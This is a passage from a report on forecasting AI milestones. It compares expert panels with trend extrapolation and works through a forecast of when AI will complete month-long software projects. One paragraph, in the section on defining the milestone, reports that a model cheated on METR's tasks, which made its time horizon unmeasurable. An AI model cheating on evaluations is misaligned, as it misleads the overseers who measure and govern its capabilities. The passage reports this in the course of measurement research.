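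| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that later answers were generally more bullish. Some of the accuracy therefore came from news that early respondents didn't have.

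These forecasters were also an unusual group, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task by 2030. Ajeya Cotra took part and came third. Long-run views made little difference to the results, since people who expected such machines before 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters had written and found that many of them had not extended the benchmark's existing trend. Some thought companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because the scores would attract scrutiny.

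### Panels against trend lines

The broadest comparison of a panel with a trend model comes from the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute also scored two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and specialists failed to beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

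That result favours trend lines, but it covers all 38 questions, not just those about AI. Many of the others were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, and the date when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The first two rows of the next table extend that record using the two doubling times METR had published in January, 131 days and 196.5 days.

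| Method | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | Date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |
| Trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours | August 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Naam puts the horizon on this measure at 26.7 hours by 1 September. That looks high beside METR's May figure, but even a third of it would exceed eight hours. Every forecast in the table was therefore probably too slow, and the trend since 2023 was the closest. The trend since 2019 barely beat the panel on the first question, and a forecaster in April would have had to choose between the two trends.

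The median expert's answer of 3.4 hours implies that the horizon doubles every 216 days, or about seven months, which is the pace METR had published a year earlier. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the experts said 2030. They may have expected progress to slow. More likely, they answered the two questions separately, and a simple calculation would have shown them that their answers conflicted.

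For the revenue question in the 2025 survey, it is unclear whether a simple growth calculation was more accurate than the median forecast. Many respondents wrote that revenue would grow two- or three-fold in a year. Tripling the starting figure they were given, $4.7 billion, makes $14 billion, which is further from the actual result of $30.4 billion than the median forecast of $16 billion. But the starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was $6.4 billion, and tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is closer than the median. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so the calculation and the median were both well below the result.

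A fourth event, AI forecasting as well as superforecasters, is still unresolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model in its tests had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and that the models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line put parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Nate Silver had said on a podcast that it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two.

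*AI forecasting in 2026* found that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems on one live leaderboard, and it questioned studies that reported parity using questions whose answers were already known. The institute has since asked its panel the same question. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer.

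This comparison rests on only three pairs of panel and trend forecasts with known results, two of them from one benchmark. All three look no more than a few years ahead, and each trend forecast was reconstructed from published rates because nobody recorded it beforehand. For the arrival of AGI, no comparison is possible yet. Cotra's 2020 model gave about 2050 and the 2019 survey gave 2060, but they defined the event differently. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of 2027 is for an AI that can replace the best human researchers, which is a narrower target than the panel's AGI.

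The events in mathematics are also a biased sample, because people notice when AI reaches a milestone 24 years earlier than forecast. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about laundry, but that error gets little attention. For the Olympiad gold, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, there appears to be no published trend forecast to compare with the surveys. Forecasters can extrapolate a benchmark score that rises gradually, but an unsolved problem has no such score.

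## How should a forecast of an AI milestone be put together?

No one has tested a complete procedure for forecasting a technology, but the evidence supports most of the individual steps. Suppose in early December 2026 a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete month-long software tasks half the time. She can define the milestone so that others can check whether it has been reached, write down a direct guess, build two small models, put ranges on their inputs, look at how far off similar forecasts have been, combine the results and decide in advance what would change her mind.

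### Defining the milestone

A forecast of an AI milestone should start by defining the milestone, because a change of wording moved the dates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers by 69 years. More recently, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June 2026 METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. A month of work is 167 hours, so the model reached a one-month horizon in June under the most generous scoring but was nearly four doublings short under the strictest.

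It also matters how precisely the tasks are specified. In March 2026 Cotra thought that agents already had a horizon of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified tasks, such as writing a C compiler, when the best horizon on METR's tasks was about 12 hours. Everyday work is less precisely specified. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

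The forecaster therefore counts the milestone as reached when an independent tester gives an AI system at least 50 real software projects, each of which would take an experienced engineer about 167 hours, and the people who wanted the software accept at least half of the results. Cheating counts as failure. She also names someone to judge from the closest published evidence if nobody runs such a test. No experiment shows that a precise definition makes a forecast more accurate, but nobody can score a forecast without one.

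### The direct guess

She writes down her direct guess before calculating anything, because seeing another number first would pull her guess towards it. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Demand Forecasting*, describe an experiment in which eight experts estimated the cost of 14 projects. Their estimates were eight times higher when they knew the customer expected a high cost than when they knew the customer expected a low one, even though the experimenters had warned them to ignore the customer's expectations. A model's output could easily have the same effect. Suppose she guesses the end of 2028.

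One person's guess is also noisy. Green and Armstrong report that seven software professionals estimated the effort for six projects twice, at least a month apart, and their two answers typically differed by 50%. Averaging repeated guesses removes some of this noise. In an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig (2009), people made an estimate, assumed it was wrong, thought about why, and then made another. The average of their two answers was more accurate than the average for people who simply estimated twice. The gain is likely to be small, as it was in Gomilsek and colleagues' experiment with facts about animals. The method takes a few minutes, but no one seems to have tested it on the arrival dates of technologies.

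A group of forecasters can use a Delphi survey. Of the 16 comparisons that Green and Armstrong reviewed, Delphi surveys were more accurate than ordinary expert surveys in 12 and less accurate in two.

Technical experts may still leave out factors outside the technology, as forecasters of driverless cars left out regulators and blocked junctions. They may also be too optimistic. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts of health technologies, cites a study of German and Austrian Delphi surveys in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be the most optimistic.

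Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan (2021) designed a hybrid form of expert elicitation that combines, over repeated rounds, the judgements of specialists in a technology with those of people who understand adoption and public policy. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology's future gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help.

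Wider ranges are probably an improvement. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) note that when people give a range they are 90% sure of, it typically contains the true value about half the time. In their experiment, IT professionals and students were about equally overconfident. But the pilot result concerns the width of the ranges, and a forecaster could widen hers without making her best guess more accurate. A briefing for the month-long milestone might cover chip supply and pending laws, but it should leave out other people's dates, which would act as anchors.

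### Two small models

Both of the forecaster's models use the simplest timeline formula but start from different measurements.

The benchmark model starts from METR's time horizon, which was about 40 hours (a working week) in November. The 167-hour milestone is 2.1 doublings away from that. The real-work model starts from OpenAI's published data on its own staff's tasks. Naam estimated a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and this work at 80% success. If the same gap holds at 50%, the real-work horizon is about 1.2 hours and the milestone is 7.1 doublings away.

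The table uses the November doubling time of 3.6 months and the two that METR published in January, 4.3 and 6.5 months.

| Model | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (from 40 hours) | July 2027 | August 2027 | January 2028 |
| Real work (from 1.2 hours) | January 2029 | June 2029 | September 2030 |

The benchmark model's date will be too early if real projects are messier than test tasks. The real-work model's date will be too late if the gap closes as companies learn to use the tools, and too early if Naam is right that the gap is widening.

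A third model could use the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Until now, estimates of this speed-up have come mainly from people's impressions of their own productivity, but METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) improved on this with a randomized experiment. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

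That figure compares two AI systems, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would have made them 2.7 times as fast, and the gain over working without AI would have more than tripled, from 50% to 170%. The study was also a pilot with a single task. The forecaster leaves this model out because nobody knows what speed-up would correspond to month-long projects.

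### Which input matters most?

She now changes one input at a time. At the middle pace, switching the starting point from the benchmark to real work delays the date by 22 months. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 6.5 months adds 6 months in the benchmark model and 20 in the real-work model. Halving the present benchmark horizon adds only about 4 months. The gap between tests and real work affects the forecast most, so an extra hour of research should go to studying that gap before the details of METR's measurements.

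A forecaster also has to ask which inputs could be wrong for the same reason. Cotra points out that METR more often guesses how long people would need for its longest tasks, instead of timing them. If those guesses are too high, both the present horizon and its recent growth are overstated. Either a horizon of 20 hours instead of 40 or the slowest doubling time would move the benchmark date from August 2027 to January 2028. Both together would move it to July 2028.

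Cotra also gives a reason to expect the last doublings to go quickly. Teams routinely split a month-long project among several people, though they can't usefully split an hour of debugging. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle much longer projects by assigning the parts to copies of itself. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

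*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would likely return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Growth had not slowed by November. The forecaster uses the middle doubling time, 4.3 months, as her central value for both models.

### Past misses as a reference class

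The most relevant reference class is earlier forecasts of the same measure. Three of them now have outcomes, at least roughly.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025: week-long tasks | 2 to 4 years | 20 months | 0.6 |
| Cotra, January 2026: a 40-hour horizon | 15 months | 10 months | 0.7 |
| AI 2027, April 2025: a four-hour horizon at 80% success | 9 months | At least 13 months | At least 1.4 |

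The first row comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and its ratio uses the middle of the range. METR predicted that AI agents would handle a wide range of such tasks, meaning they would succeed slightly more than half the time. The 15 months in the second row is how long it would have taken to reach 40 hours at the pace implied by Cotra's January forecast.

Two of the forecasts were too late and one was too early, and the typical miss was a factor of about 1.6. Three cases from one short period can't justify moving the date in either direction, but they give a rough idea of how wide the range should be. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so the forecaster rounds the typical miss up to a factor of 2, based purely on judgement.

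For milestones with no such record, Green and Armstrong recommend structured analogies. Experts list similar past cases and rate how similar each one is, and the outcome of the closest one becomes the forecast. The evidence is limited but promising. In eight real conflicts, forecasts made this way were 41% more accurate than unaided judgement. In a study of 19 unreleased films, box office forecasts based on similar films had less than half the error of a simple and a complex statistical model.

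### Combining the forecasts

Averaging two forecasts helps when their errors are in opposite directions. If one forecast is twice the true value and the other is half of it, their geometric mean is exactly right. If both miss on the same side, the average is more accurate than the worse forecast but less accurate than the better one. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, the experts and the models missed on the same side for the six energy technologies, so averaging their forecasts would mostly have been less accurate than using the models alone.

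The best evidence on mixing models with human judgement comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues combined monthly forecasts from two crowds, collected in the first half of 2021, with forecasts from computer models. Adding the crowds' forecasts improved predictions of cases but made little difference to predictions of deaths. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* also suggests that people and models have different strengths, and that seeing a model's forecast could help people judge how uncertain to be. These forecasts looked only weeks ahead and the forecasters soon learned the results, so they tested the method under easier conditions than a forecast years ahead would.

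According to *Resources*, a magazine about environmental economics, forecasts should combine experts' full ranges instead of their best guesses, and give more weight to experts whose ranges have been reliable. The forecaster has no such record for her three methods, so she weights them equally. She doesn't weight them by confidence because DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found that more confident forecasters were less accurate.

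She needs a probability for each date from each method. If a method's median wait is m months and the typical miss is a factor of 2, then

P(arrival within T months) = Φ(log₂(T ÷ m))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. The median waits from 1 December 2026 are 8.9 months for the benchmark model, 30.6 for the real-work model and 25 for her direct guess.

| By the end of | Benchmark model | Real-work model | Direct guess | Average |
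|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 71% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| 2028 | 93% | 39% | 50% | 61% |
| 2029 | 98% | 61% | 71% | 77% |
| 2030 | 99% | 75% | 83% | 86% |

The combined median is July 2028. There is a 10% chance that the milestone arrives by late May 2027 and a 90% chance by September 2031. The median would be February 2028 without the real-work model, April 2028 without the direct guess, and March 2029 without the benchmark model.

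### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

The forecaster should write down now what she expects to happen next. If the doubling time is 4.3 months, METR's 50% horizon should reach 80 hours around the end of March 2027. At the slowest pace in her table, it would get there in early June. If it is still below 80 hours in mid-June, even her slowest assumption was too fast.

The real-work figure matters more. OpenAI's 80% horizon on its staff's tasks was about 12 minutes on 1 September. At the middle pace it should reach 24 minutes by about 10 January, and at the slowest pace by mid-March.

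She can also decide how the weights will change. Each method's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The benchmark model gives a 29% chance that the milestone will not arrive by the end of 2027, the real-work model 89% and the direct guess 83%. If it has not arrived by then, the weights would go from a third each to 15%, 44% and 41%.

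Choosing these rules early protects against selecting the model runs that match a surprising new report, as the AI Futures Project did in November 2026. No one has shown that this step makes forecasts more accurate, so it rests on judgement alone.

*Future Indices*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, offers a way to use disagreements between a model and a person. It breaks a scenario into near-term measures, asks a crowd to forecast them and looks for places where the crowd's forecast differs from a projection of past data. Here the forecaster's direct guess is 16 months later than the benchmark model's date, so she should write down why. If her reason is the gap between tests and real work, she has counted that gap twice, once in the real-work model and once in her guess.

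The forecaster should track a measure that is as close as possible to the milestone. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI into one score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software version. For a software milestone, the software version is the relevant one.

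### Objections to modelling

The forecast of July 2028 is less exact than it sounds. Its central 80% covers more than four years, and two choices that affect it, the direct guess and the typical miss, are partly invented. Readers will remember only the date, so the forecaster should publish the probabilities for each year beside it.

A modeller can also choose inputs until the answer feels right. In the table of models above, published doubling times and starting points give dates from July 2027 to September 2030. Modellers have the same freedom where the data are much better. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) lists learning rates for solar panels from 13 studies, ranging from 10% to 47%. After four doublings of production, a 10% rate would leave the cost at 66% of its starting level, and a 47% rate would leave it at 8%. Gambhir and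 colleagues conclude that forecasters should not rely on learning curves alone. They suggest that leaving out wider processes of innovation contributed to forecasts that were too optimistic about nuclear power and too pessimistic about offshore wind.

A person making a direct guess has as much freedom as someone building a model, but nobody can see how she uses it. There is also some evidence that writing down a rule helps by making judgement consistent. In a method called judgmental bootstrapping, researchers fit a simple formula to an expert's past judgements and then forecast with the formula. Green and Armstrong report that the formulas beat unaided judgement in 8 of 11 comparisons and typically reduced error by about 6%. The one failure came when the experts had relied heavily on a misleading factor, which the formula applied every time.

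Elaborate models are harder to defend. Green and Armstrong advise against complex methods, though they also advise against intuition. Their advice is consistent with two findings: large climate-policy models have forecast solar power poorly, and complicated calculations produced wild answers in Salikutluk and Jäkel's experiment. A fifth or sixth input to the forecaster's models would add its own error, and she has no good measurements left to use for it.

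### One long calculation or many rough ones

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued for weighing many rough considerations instead of relying on one long calculation, in which one badly mistaken input can ruin the answer. If each line of reasoning has limited influence, and uncertain ones have less, a single mistake can't do as much damage. With the equal weights above, the benchmark model can't move the combined probability for any year by more than 33 percentage points, however wrong it is.

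One reply is that the considerations may not be independent. The forecaster's two models share a doubling time, so an error in it would shift both dates in the same direction and make two of her three votes wrong together. The AI Futures Project's three methods had the same weakness.

Another reply is that someone has to choose the weights, and weights are harder to dispute than the inputs to a formula. A critic can show that a doubling time is out of date, but can't easily show that "some weight" is the wrong amount to give a consideration. Limiting the influence of each argument also makes a forecast less accurate when one argument is much better than the rest. The teams that modelled solar power weighed a steady trend against several reasons for caution, and the trend continued.

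The forecaster can use Brier scores to measure what she gains and loses from this protection. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, the benchmark model's 71% would score 0.09 and her combined 33% would score 0.45. If it doesn't, the benchmark model would score 0.50 and the combined forecast 0.11.
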